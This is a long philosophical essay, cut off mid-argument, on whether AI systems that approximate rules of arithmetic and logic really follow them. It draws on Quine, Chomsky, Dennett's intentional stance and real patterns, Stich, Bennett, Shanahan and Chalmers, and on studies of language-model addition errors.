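# Whether AI Systems That Approximate Rules Really Follow Them or Reason

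## What it means to follow a rule, and what it means to come close

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often, but not always, give the answers that a rule of arithmetic, grammar or logic requires. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such systems. On one view, behaviour that comes close enough to the rule counts as following it, and a system whose conclusions mostly respect logic is reasoning. On the opposing view, the system only produces output that looks like a rule-follower's. The disagreement goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, published in 1953, and to a dispute among linguists and philosophers in the 1960s over whether speakers of a language follow its grammar.

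An imaginary machine takes in two whole numbers and prints a third. On short sums it prints the right total 98% of the time, and on numbers of thirty or forty digits it does much worse. Nobody has examined how it works. At least three descriptions fit that record. The machine may follow the rule of addition and sometimes make mistakes. It may perfectly follow a different rule that agrees with addition on most short sums. Or it may follow no rule, but have some internal mechanism that often makes its output match the right total. The record does establish "competent approximation", a neutral term for behaviour that matches a rule in most cases of interest, whether or not the rule plays any part in producing it.

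### Rules that fit and rules that guide

A thing conforms to a rule when its behavior matches the rule, whatever the cause, and follows the rule when it behaves that way because of the rule. Planets conform to Kepler's laws of orbital motion without consulting them. A child adding in columns follows a rule if, when a column comes to 14, she writes down the 4 and carries the one because that is the rule. Most of the dispute is about what it takes for something to behave a certain way because of a rule.

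A departure from the rule is also a mistake in the child's case but not in the planet's. Planets keep to Kepler's laws only approximately because they pull on one another, so astronomers conclude that the laws describe their paths imperfectly. When the child forgets to carry, the mistake is hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates this notion of correctness with a series. Someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2" continues correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. Which continuation is correct depends on the rule the writer was following, but the first five numbers fit any number of rules. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this problem into a sceptical argument about addition itself.

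Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, called the two relations fitting and guiding. In his account, a rule fits behavior if it describes it truly, as the law of falling bodies describes a dropped stone, and guides behavior if it helps cause it. He imagined two systems of English grammar, one modelled on Latin grammars and the other more streamlined, that count exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, boys at another by the second, and they end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Quine also required that a person guided by a rule know it and be able to state it. Native speakers of English mostly fail that test, so both grammars fit their speech but neither guides it.

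The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers took a position in between. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) holds that every speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that assigns a structure to each sentence, and need not be aware of the rules or even able to become aware of them. Philosophers call such rules tacit, because the speaker obeys them but cannot state them. A good reason to accept the idea is that people understand sentences they have never met before, so they cannot have learned their language one sentence at a time.

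Quine accepted that much. He resisted the further claim that when two grammars allow the same sentences, one is really in the speaker's mind and the other is not. Suppose the first grammar groups a sentence ABC as AB followed by C, and the second as A followed by BC. Quine argued that asking speakers which grouping is right would not help, because linguists have not yet explained what the question means. The evidence would have to come from something else speakers are disposed to do, perhaps accepting certain transformations or inferences and rejecting others. Quine was asking for criteria, and he allowed that linguists might find some. King reports in *Quine and Chomsky* a general consensus that Chomsky answered the criticism, but argues that he did not.

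The invented machine prints numbers but cannot state any rule, so by Quine's strict test it follows none. By the same test, English speakers do not follow English grammar. Anyone who thinks they do needs the intermediate category, and the machine is then at least a candidate for it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* sets out the usual argument about what it takes for a speaker or a machine to follow a rule. The rule must help to explain the agent's behavior by being one of its causes, and it can be a cause only if the agent knows it or somehow has it present to mind. A cyclist who rounds a corner satisfies a complicated set of equations, but the equations do not cause her to keep her balance, and she does not need to know them.

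The last step of that argument seems the weakest. A rule might shape behaviour through the way a mechanism is built, without being known in any ordinary sense. Some philosophers therefore treat competence in a language as a skill, like swimming. On their view, a grammar describes this skill, but the speaker doesn't know the grammar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor instead widened the notion of knowledge. He argued that if the best simulation of an organism's behaviour works by running through certain instructions, the organism tacitly knows those instructions, since like effects have like causes. Quine's schoolboys count against that principle as it stands, because their speech is alike but has different causes.

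Others think no internal cause would be enough. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Jonathan Bennett used an example about bees to raise the related question of whether a rule-follower must be able to recognise its own mistakes.

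### Competence, performance and human error

Following a rule can't require getting it right every time, because nobody does. Chomsky accounted for this by separating competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. He attributed the many false starts and departures from the rules in natural speech to distraction, lapses of attention and the limits of memory. On his account, the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is grammatical even though hardly anyone can understand it at first hearing.

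Arithmetic is a cleaner case, because a wrong answer often reveals the procedure that produced it. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on an analysis of several thousand pupils' tests, much of it on subtraction, and distinguished bugs from slips. A bug is a slightly wrong procedure that the pupil carries out faithfully, such as borrowing in every column whether or not it is needed. Brown and VanLehn attributed a bug to a pupil only if it reproduced the pupil's answers to an entire test, including the exact wrong digits. A slip is an unintended action. Two pupils may get the same mark, but in the terms of the adding machine, the one with a bug follows some other rule, while the one who slips follows the right rule and makes a mistake in applying it.

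The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, though. Someone could use it to claim that Mars has a perfect competence in ellipses and that Jupiter's interference causes its deviations. Calling an error a slip assumes that the system has the rule, and that assumption needs evidence other than the error itself. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a system can succeed on a test because it met the same items during training or because a superficial feature correlates with the right answers. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

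### Programs and language models

A conventional computer program consists of explicit instructions. A programmer who writes an adding routine spells out the steps: line up the digits, add the rightmost column, write down the units, carry one if the total exceeds nine, move left. Anyone who can read the code can find the line that does the carrying. A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, adjusting the weights a little after each example to improve the predictions. They then train it further on sample conversations, on people's rankings of its answers and often on problems whose answers a computer can check. None of this training writes a line of code for carrying. If the model carries the one, it does so somewhere in the multiplication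 and addition of its many weights, and researchers have to search for where.

Some language models have behaved much like the invented machine. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models, including the 2025 systems GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hundred random sums at each length from one to a hundred digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini that could run code and usually used a short program to do the sum. Most errors were of two types. The model either misaligned the two numbers by a few places or got a borderline carry wrong, carrying when a column came to 9 or failing to carry when it came to 10. These two types made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

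The carrying errors looked largely like independent slips. If a model fails on each borderline carry with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the invented machine fails on one borderline carry in fifty, it will get right 98% of sums with one such carry, about 82% of those with ten and about 36% of those with fifty. A rule-follower that slipped at a constant rate would show the same steep decline on long sums, so the decline does not show that the machine lacks the rule. The pattern of errors does not show that it has the rule either, because a mechanism that merely estimated whether a column was big enough to carry would also go wrong mostly at column totals of 9 and 10.

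It is unclear which score to judge a model by. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right on its maximal reasoning setting and 76.6% on its minimal one. One could treat the higher score as the model's competence and attribute the lower one to performance, as one would for a pupil forced to add without paper. Or one could say that only the procedure with the extra working adds well. The choice of test matters too. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, notes that OpenAI's o1-mini multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when multiplying six digits by eight. The essay points out that a nine-year-old who managed the four-digit problems would pass, and nobody would set her the longer ones.

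### Reasoning, statistics and rules

These questions matter beyond arithmetic because philosophers and logicians often describe inference as moving between thoughts according to rules. For example, a reasoner can use modus ponens to move from "if it rained, the road is wet" and "it rained" to "the road is wet", and the same rule applies to any subject. Millière and Buckner contrast this with association, in which one particular content prompts another, as "Curiosity killed the" prompts "cat". If rule-following separates inference from association, then doubting that a system follows rules also means doubting that it reasons, though theories of inference differ over what else a reasoner must do. Exact conformity is too strict a standard for reasoning too, since people accept invalid arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable, and psychologists still count them as reasoners.

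A system can use statistics and follow rules at the same time, contrary to the popular account that older AI followed rules while language models rely on statistics and so neither follow rules nor reason. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* observes that a language model executes a very complicated rule that turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large matrices and turns the result back into text. The open question is whether, when the text is a sum, that calculation amounts to something simpler, such as addition. Explicit instructions do not guarantee exact results. A program that stores numbers in the usual floating-point format executes its instructions faultlessly and still loses the final digits of whole numbers longer than about sixteen digits.

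The word "statistical" fairly describes how a model acquires its weights, but it doesn't settle what the trained weights do. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model only predicts text because developers trained it to predict text. They describe a small network that researchers trained to trace the values of variables through simple programs. It relied at first on shallow shortcuts but later learned a general procedure that worked for any variables and values. The evidence is less clear-cut for large models trained on ordinary text. Millière and Buckner also cite a general mechanism for syllogisms, which a model's knowledge of the world can override when the conclusion conflicts with it.

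## Dennett's intentional stance and the proposal to round up

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for counting a close approximation as the real thing. He started with the practical question of how to predict what a complicated object will do next, and concluded that anything people can reliably predict by treating it as a rational believer is a believer. Nothing people have predicted this way is perfectly rational, so his standard for belief has to allow for mistakes.

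### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player could take the physical stance, finding out the machine's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace each input through the circuits to a move. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. A programmer might instead take the design stance, following the program's instructions by hand and assuming that every part works. A player who takes the intentional stance works out the best move from the rules, the aim of checkmate and the position on the board, and expects the computer to make it, without considering the circuits or the program.

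The intentional stance is the riskiest because it assumes both that the machine is working and that its design is good. Dennett thought it was still the only practical choice against the best programs of 1971, which were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. He saw the choice of stance as a matter of convenience. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

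Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the method in steps. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule, these are all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Next, the predictor works out which desires the object ought to have, which for a living creature include survival, food and comfort. Finally, the predictor expects the object to do what an agent with those beliefs and desires should do.

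A mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at another on its right. We can predict that it will go right without knowing anything about its training or its brain. To do so, we credit the mouse with two beliefs, that there is a cat to the left and that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left, and we expect it to draw the conclusion. Dennett therefore held that we must assume that the mouse follows rules of logic such as modus ponens, because we could predict nothing from beliefs that led to no conclusions. He did not mind whether we credited the mouse with a rule that takes it from A to B or with the belief "if A then B", since the predictions would be the same. His claim that the mouse follows modus ponens is about which description predicts its behaviour, and it leaves open whether anything in the mouse corresponds to the rule.

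The imaginary adding machine from the previous section, which gets 98% of short sums right, is easy to predict in the same way. If we treat it as wanting the right total and being able to add, we expect it to print 83 when it receives 47 and 36. In a similar example, Dennett said that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, he would bet that more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, and he would expect the same of any Martians he could talk to. He bases this bet on the right answer and assumes nothing about how mathematicians work it out, so winning it cannot confirm any theory of how they do.

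Dennett called the intentional stance vacuous as psychology because it takes intelligence for granted and so cannot explain it. He compared every use of the stance in a scientific theory to a loan that theorists must eventually repay. They may describe one part of a brain as sending a message to another, but this assumes that the second part can understand messages. To repay the loan, they must find a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything.

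### Where the approximation comes in

An ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradict itself. No actual agent comes close. Dennett recommended starting from the ideal and revising downward as the evidence requires, so every statement about what someone believes or infers begins as an idealisation. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, takes a similar view. It holds that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that critics destroy them unfairly by demanding a definition that settles every conceivable case.

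Dennett described a creature that obeys modus ponens on some subjects and not on others. An observer could stop crediting it with modus ponens and credit it with a separate rule for each subject on which it makes the inference. Each downward revision of this kind makes prediction more cumbersome, and after enough of them the observer does better to stop assuming rationality and predict from the creature's design. The creature resembles the language model that Millière and Buckner mention, whose knowledge of the world can override its general handling of syllogisms.

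Dennett used an example from chess to argue that even if nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, a theory of belief shouldn't include a permitted level of error. Suppose that in a large population of poor players, the average game contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. Saying that these people play a different game, whose rules allow three illegal moves, would confuse "the norm they follow with what gets by in their world". A player caught making an illegal move has to take it back and can't cite a rule that excuses it.

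The same goes for sums. If the machine adds, the standard it should meet is the ordinary one, not 98% accuracy, and it gets about one short sum in fifty wrong. But the chess example is persuasive partly because the players know the rules and would accept correction, and nobody has shown that the machine knows the rules of addition or would accept correction.

### Patterns with exceptions

If every attribution of belief or inference is an idealisation, each looks strictly false. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that an imperfect pattern can still really be there. He printed six small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, his program alternated ten black dots with ten white, producing five black bars, while random noise changed some of the dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. One could instead send the description "ten black,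 ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

The noise in the six pictures ranged from 1% to 50%. It takes ten bits to pick out one dot among 900, so at 1% noise the nine exceptions cost only 90 bits. At 10% noise there are ninety exceptions, and listing them one at a time costs 900 bits and saves nothing. More economical codes exist. If a fraction p of the dots are exceptions, the best code needs on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per dot to mark them, which gives these figures for a picture of 900 dots:

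| Noise | Exceptions | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Describing the bars takes perhaps another fifty bits. The bars are therefore still a real pattern at 33% noise, but barely. At 50% noise, no pattern is left, and the description is slightly longer than the dot-by-dot version.

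The test also works on the adding machine. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Their totals run from 0 to 198, so each printed answer takes eight bits and the full list of answers takes 80,000. The same record can be described as addition with exceptions. Each exception needs fourteen bits to identify the sum and eight to give the machine's answer. If the rule of addition takes 500 bits to state and the machine gets 200 sums wrong, the exceptions take 4,400 bits and the whole description takes 4,900, about a sixteenth of the full list. Even with this crude code, the description is shorter than the list until the machine gets more than about 3,600 sums wrong. By this test, addition is a real pattern in the machine's output even if only two in three of its answers are right.

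This test is easy to pass, and it cannot distinguish following a rule from merely conforming to it. Kepler's ellipses plus a list of deviations also describe the planets' positions much more briefly than a complete table would, yet no one thinks that planets follow Kepler's laws the way a person follows a rule. The test does establish that competent approximation is an objective matter, because whether a machine's record compresses in this way doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to machines.

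One set of data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and allows for few. Both can get rich. With the adding machine, Jones might bet on addition with 2% errors, while Brown might notice that the total is ten too low whenever the first number is 37, which accounts for half of the 200 mistakes. If adding that clause to the rule takes another 100 bits, Brown's whole description comes to 2,800. Brown now treats 100 of the outputs that Jones counts as errors as part of the pattern. Dennett believed that in some such cases no further fact would settle who was right. He described two people who agree exactly about an artefact's future behaviour but interpret it as two different computing machines, and so disagree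 about which of its outputs are mistakes. He thought there was no answer to the question of which machine it really is.

### What produces the pattern

Jerry Fodor thought that the patterns people describe in terms of belief must come from an orderly process inside the head. In his view, the process operates on sentence-like structures in the brain exactly as the rules require, and fatigue, distraction and other interference then spoil some of its results. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance suggests something similar. Dennett pointed out that his own bar pictures were made this way, by adding noise to a perfect pattern.

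Dennett then made very similar bars by nearly the reverse method. He began with a fuzzy picture in which black dots clustered around five positions. A program repeatedly picked a small window at random and changed all the dots in it to the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although no step contained a rule about tens. Someone who looked closely could tell the two kinds of picture apart, because the second method more often puts an edge a dot or two out of place. But Dennett argued that it can be reasonable to ignore this difference and describe both as bars.

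Whether rounding up is reasonable depends on what one wants to know. The difference hardly matters for predicting the next dot, but it may matter a great deal for deciding whether a system follows a rule, since on many accounts that depends on what produced the behaviour. Dennett thought philosophers had overlooked a kind of regularity that lies between planets obeying the laws of physics and people consulting a rule. A bird's wing respects the principles of aerodynamics because selection favoured wings that did, although nothing in the bird states those principles. Similarly, a rule of thought may be one that a good designer would choose, and a system that shapes itself through trial and error may settle into it without ever representing it. The system then behaves as it does, in a sense, because of the rule, since behaviour that broke the rule would have been eliminated. The training of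 a neural network, which strengthens whatever improves its answers, seems to fit this description. For a particular network, one would still have to show that training favoured the rule itself and not some shortcut that gave the same answers.

Exact rules at one level are compatible with approximate ones at another. Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. One simple law determines every change. Enthusiasts have shown that an arrangement of roughly ten trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer, and such a computer could play chess. An observer could predict its next move by computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good move would be. The second method is far quicker but sometimes wrong. Similarly, the multiplications inside a language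 model follow exact instructions, but the sums it prints are only mostly correct.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account amounts to, and proposes a stricter condition based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern's terms. This condition would rule out cases in which the pattern comes mostly from the interpreter. For example, an adding machine would fail if its outputs could be read as totals only with a long and irregular codebook.

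### Sorta adding

"Rounding up" means describing a system that nearly meets the ideal for a concept as falling under that concept. The term sums up Dennett's practice, though his own word, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), was "sorta". He wrote that computers sorta read and sorta understand their instructions. A complicated system is made of parts that each do some task well enough for the next level up to rely on, and those parts are made of simpler ones, down to parts so simple that no one is tempted to call them intelligent. The word "sorta" lets a theorist describe what a part does without claiming that the part fully understands what it is doing.

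One of his examples in that book is the register machine, an idealised computer with a row of memory locations that hold numbers. It can add one to a location, subtract one from a location (or do something else if that location is empty), and stop. To add two numbers, it subtracts one from the first location, adds one to the second, and repeats until the first is empty. It does arithmetic perfectly but understands nothing. A system that adds can therefore fall short of a person in two unrelated ways. It can get some answers wrong, as the imaginary adding machine does, or get them all right without any grasp of what a number is. Dennett proposed to be lenient about both, but an argument for tolerating errors does not by itself justify tolerating a lack of understanding.

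A syntactic engine responds to the physical form of signals, such as their shape, voltage or chemistry. A semantic engine would respond directly to what they mean. A brain is made of molecules that obey physics and chemistry, and none of them can detect a meaning. *Intuition Pumps* compares a true semantic engine to a perpetual-motion machine, which physics does not allow. Yet people seem to be semantic engines, since they leave a burning building whether they learn of the fire from a shout, a bell or a note. In *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), Dennett recalls concluding that a brain can only approximate the responsiveness to meaning that everyday talk about minds assumes. Evolution could design brains that do the right thing with high reliability, as if they were reading the meanings.

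What follows for the adding machine depends on how one takes all this, and Dennett's writings support at least three readings.

On one reading, talk of beliefs and rules is a useful fiction. Dennett said in 1971 that his definition did not imply that chess computers really have beliefs, only that people can predict their moves by crediting them with beliefs. A few years later he called such states "idealized fictions". On this reading, the adding machine does not really add, although it is useful to speak as if it did.

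Other passages suggest that to "sorta" do something is to do it to a lesser degree. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving object it sees, and Dennett noted that people say it "believes" the object is its mother but put the word in inverted commas. The less adaptable the behaviour, the more they hedge. "Sorta" makes this hedge explicit. On this reading, the adding machine adds to some extent, and a child who can also check her work and count out change does so to a greater extent.

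On the boldest reading, the only kind of belief is the kind the intentional stance attributes. In 1981 Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". If brains are also syntactic engines, which respond to the form of signals rather than their meaning, then people too only approximate ideal believers and adders, and they have no superior kind of believing or adding that machines lack.

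The fiction reading is the hardest to reconcile with Dennett's later work, since he insisted in 1981 that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon. To explain why, he imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords without thinking of him as a person. If they see only the physics, they miss that he could have ordered the same 500 shares in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a fact about the world.

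The other two readings are reasonably compatible, since all believers may be of one kind even if the patterns in their behaviour vary in richness. The weak point is the step from brains to machines. Even if human understanding is an approximation built from parts that understand nothing, it does not follow that every device with similar outputs understands too, because how the approximation comes about might matter. John Searle, who held that computers have only as-if intentionality, rejected this step. Defenders of rounding up reply that without it the successes of machine reasoning would go unexplained.

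### People who reason badly

The philosopher Stephen Stich admired much of this account but thought its ideal of rationality misdescribed ordinary people. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from 1981, Stich (2011) gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change. Dennett had written that when someone fails to act as predicted, people look first for an unusual belief or aim. On this view, they would suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. Stich replied that everybody's first assumption is that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head.

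Explanations of this kind are common. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he made a mistake in a hand calculation, or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. An ideally rational agent could make neither mistake. Stich also described a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. The engineer's data logically implied an equation that any competent colleague would have recognised as a danger sign, but showing that implication required a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident. If people believed everything that follows from their beliefs, the engineer would have known of the danger and would be to blame.

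Stich found two lines of defence in Dennett's work. On the hard line, the ideal stays and describing people as irrational verges on incoherence. Stich objected that psychologists who study errors in reasoning would then be studying nothing. The soft line starts from the ideal but allows imperfect versions of it, each with specified weaknesses in memory or logic. Dennett came close to the soft line in a passage that Stich quotes from another paper, *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981). He granted that people learn much from experience about one another's failings and use it to correct their predictions, but he insisted that they add this knowledge to a framework of what it would be rational to think. A chess player, for example, may predict that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved. Dennett considered this a rough generalisation about human frailty, and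 held that anyone who made it rigorous would be predicting from the design stance.

Bie and colleagues' findings about arithmetic fit this mixed picture. The ideal predicts most of the models' answers, and a fact about how the models work, their trouble with borderline carries, predicts many of the rest. But the soft line shows only that Dennett can accommodate mistakes, not that the ideal is needed. Stich proposed a rival measure, in which people compare others with themselves. A familiar mistake causes no difficulty because the observer could have made it too, but a bizarre one makes it hard to say what the other person believes.

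Dennett seems to have the stronger case on arithmetic, since 82 would be the wrong answer to 47 plus 36 whatever observers said. Stich's doubts are harder to answer on the wider question of what an agent ought to believe. He asked whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory that vortices carry the planets around, and no theory of rationality settles that. But Stich's measure is awkward to apply to machines, because the stranger a system's mistakes are, the less it counts as reasoning, even if it makes very few.

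Stich also argued against the claim that predictability is all there is to belief. Dennett had conceded that people would stop regarding someone as a believer if they discovered that Martians were controlling him by radio. Yet he would be just as predictable after the discovery as before. Dennett might have replied that the beliefs belong to the Martians, but finding out whose beliefs they are requires looking beyond the behaviour to its cause.

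### The thermostat problem

Dennett was willing to apply the stance to things as simple as a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He excluded objects such as a lectern. One could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this predicts nothing that people didn't already know. He placed thermostats at the bottom of a scale. The same device attached to a water tank would regulate the water level equally well, so its states are barely about temperature. As it gains an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel, there are fewer and fewer other jobs it could do, until its states are as clearly about the heat of that room as a person's beliefs would be.

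Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agreed with most of this but thought that talk of a stance made it sound as though anyone could describe anything as a believer. He proposed a "unity condition", under which an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a trace of a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal runs, climbs, swims or digs in response to various sights, sounds and smells. In each case it does something likely to get it food, and no list of stimuli and movements captures this common feature. The thermostat is like the sea creature, which in Bennett's view explains why people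 feel that it is simply wrong to credit thermostats with thoughts.

The condition also gives some basis for calling an output an error. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but sometimes swallows a fly-sized piece of windblown bark. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may have judged only that something small and dark was coming, which was correct. Bennett suggested looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it has other ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is after flies and the bark was a mistake. A vending machine that accepts both American and Panamanian coins has no such wider behaviour, and Bennett saw no need to say that either coin fools it.

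This seems an improvement on Dennett's version, because it specifies what a system must do before the stance is justified. But it is a condition on having beliefs and aims, and it does not carry over neatly to rules. A pocket calculator, for example, adds very reliably but fails the unity condition, because it takes one kind of input and produces one kind of output through a single well-understood mechanism. A language model is better placed to meet the condition. If it gives the right total when the sum arrives as digits, as words, as a shopping list or in the middle of a story, then printing the total may be the only thing its responses have in common. Tests that present a problem in only one format cannot show this.

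### Shanahan and Chalmers on language models

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, discussed the intentional stance in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He had no objection to remarks such as "my phone thinks we're in a different time zone", which everybody understands as shorthand. He worried that language models are so fluent that people will forget such remarks are shorthand. In his description, a model asked who first walked on the Moon is really answering which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of text. He described reasoning the same way. A theorem-proving program follows the rules of logic because its designers built it to. A model that completes "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human, therefore" may print the same conclusion, but it does so by predicting text.

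Many readers took Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" as an argument that models cannot reason because they predict words, which would be an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. In a short 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan said that he had not meant the paper as a reductionist argument and did not hold such a view. He was concerned with how people use words like "believes" and "knows", in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later writing, and not with what language models ultimately are. So he neither supports nor opposes rounding up as a general policy. He asks speakers to notice how far the circumstances in which they apply such words to a model differ from those in which they learned them.

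In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a vocabulary that both sides can use. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour is suitably interpretable as that of something with the corresponding belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. This is close to Dennett's account of belief, except that Chalmers does not claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. A follower of Dennett and someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or a particular kind of internal structure, can therefore agree about which quasi-beliefs a model has while disagreeing about whether they are beliefs.

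The prefix "quasi" extends naturally to rules, although Chalmers's definition does not go that far. A system quasi-adds if we can interpret its behaviour as following the rule of addition with occasional slips. The imaginary machine quasi-adds on short sums, and so do the language models that researchers have tested. People who disagree about rounding up can accept both claims, and they then disagree about whether, and on what evidence, one may drop the "quasi".

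## The argument that machine reasoning is unexplained without rounding up

The case for dropping Chalmers's "quasi" and saying that a machine adds is largely that this would explain why it keeps getting sums right, including sums nobody has set before. Anyone who denies that it adds seems to need another explanation. An older puzzle about how a mechanism could reason at all underlies this argument.

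### How a mechanism could reason

In *Semantic engines*, an introduction to the philosophy of cognitive science, Haugeland (1981) contrasted the rules of reason with the laws of physics. Particles always obey physics automatically, whereas people have to work at being reasonable and often fail. Whether someone has applied a rule of reason correctly also depends on what the thoughts mean. From "if the bank is closed, we can't get cash" and "the bank is closed", it follows that we can't get cash only if both sentences are about the same sort of bank. So it seems that some part of the mind must understand the thoughts and apply the rules to them. If that part really understands, it is itself a little reasoner, and nobody has explained how it reasons. If it is only a mechanism, it responds to physical forces and not to meanings, so it does not seem to reason.

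The solution starts with games such as peg solitaire, which are defined by tokens, a starting position and a list of permitted moves. It doesn't matter what the pegs are made of or stand for. Haugeland pointed out that people can do algebra in the same way. A player may cancel a term that appears on both sides of an equation without knowing what the letters mean. Mathematicians have chosen the permitted moves so that true formulas lead only to true formulas. A machine that starts from true formulas and makes only permitted moves therefore prints only truths, and "the semantics will take care of itself". The philosopher J.-M. Kuczynski gives the small example of a device that receives "(P or Q) and not Q" and prints "P". Physical processes drive every step, and engineers have arranged them so that the output follows logically from the input.

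Column addition also works like this. A table of totals for the hundred pairs of digits and an instruction for carrying determine which shapes the machine prints. A short proof shows that those shapes always name the right total, but the machine can print them without it.

This solution covers only machines whose moves never lead from truth to falsehood. Haugeland knew that most intelligent behaviour is different. A chess program may use the rule of thumb that one should never trade a queen for a pawn. It can apply the rule perfectly and still miss a brilliant sacrifice, so a machine can "infallibly follow quite fallible rules". Replies in conversation must be relevant and sensible as well as true, and Haugeland had no formal rules that would keep them so. He counted this among the deepest challenges for cognitive science. Like the chess program, the imaginary adding machine sometimes goes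 wrong. Nobody can prove that its steps always lead to the right total, so its success needs a different explanation.

### The argument in steps

Dennett's writings suggest the following argument, though he did not set it out in this form:

1. Over a wide range of cases, including new ones, a machine's outputs match what a rule or an argument supports.
2. The match is too good to be a coincidence, so something explains it.
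3. A purely physical account of the machine predicts each output but does not explain why the outputs are correct.
4. The hypothesis that the machine adds, or infers, does explain this.
5. So anyone who refuses to say that the machine adds, or infers, leaves the match a coincidence.

When the machine makes mistakes, accepting the fourth step means rounding up. The argument is supposed to show that the alternative is worse.

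Pure luck is easy to exclude. A device that printed totals between 0 and 198 at random would get 98 or more out of a hundred short sums right less than once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. Observers could also create the match by reading the outputs in a convenient way. Haugeland imagined a machine that prints strings such as "=÷3−1−8", which look like gibberish. There are more than a trillion ways to reassign the ten digits and five arithmetical signs. One of them turns this string into 98 − 6 = 62, which is false, and another turns it into 12 × 4 = 48, which is true. Only the second also makes the machine's other outputs true and predicts new ones, which an arbitrary reading would not keep doing. For example, a line that begins "7401" reads as "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol should be the one that stands for three.

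The third step is harder to establish. Dennett defended it with two stories.

### The Martian and the telephone call

The Martian physicists who watch Dennett's stockbroker come from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He objected that if being a believer means being predictable from the intentional stance, people might be believers only to observers who cannot predict them using physics alone. Dennett used the stockbroker as part of his reply.

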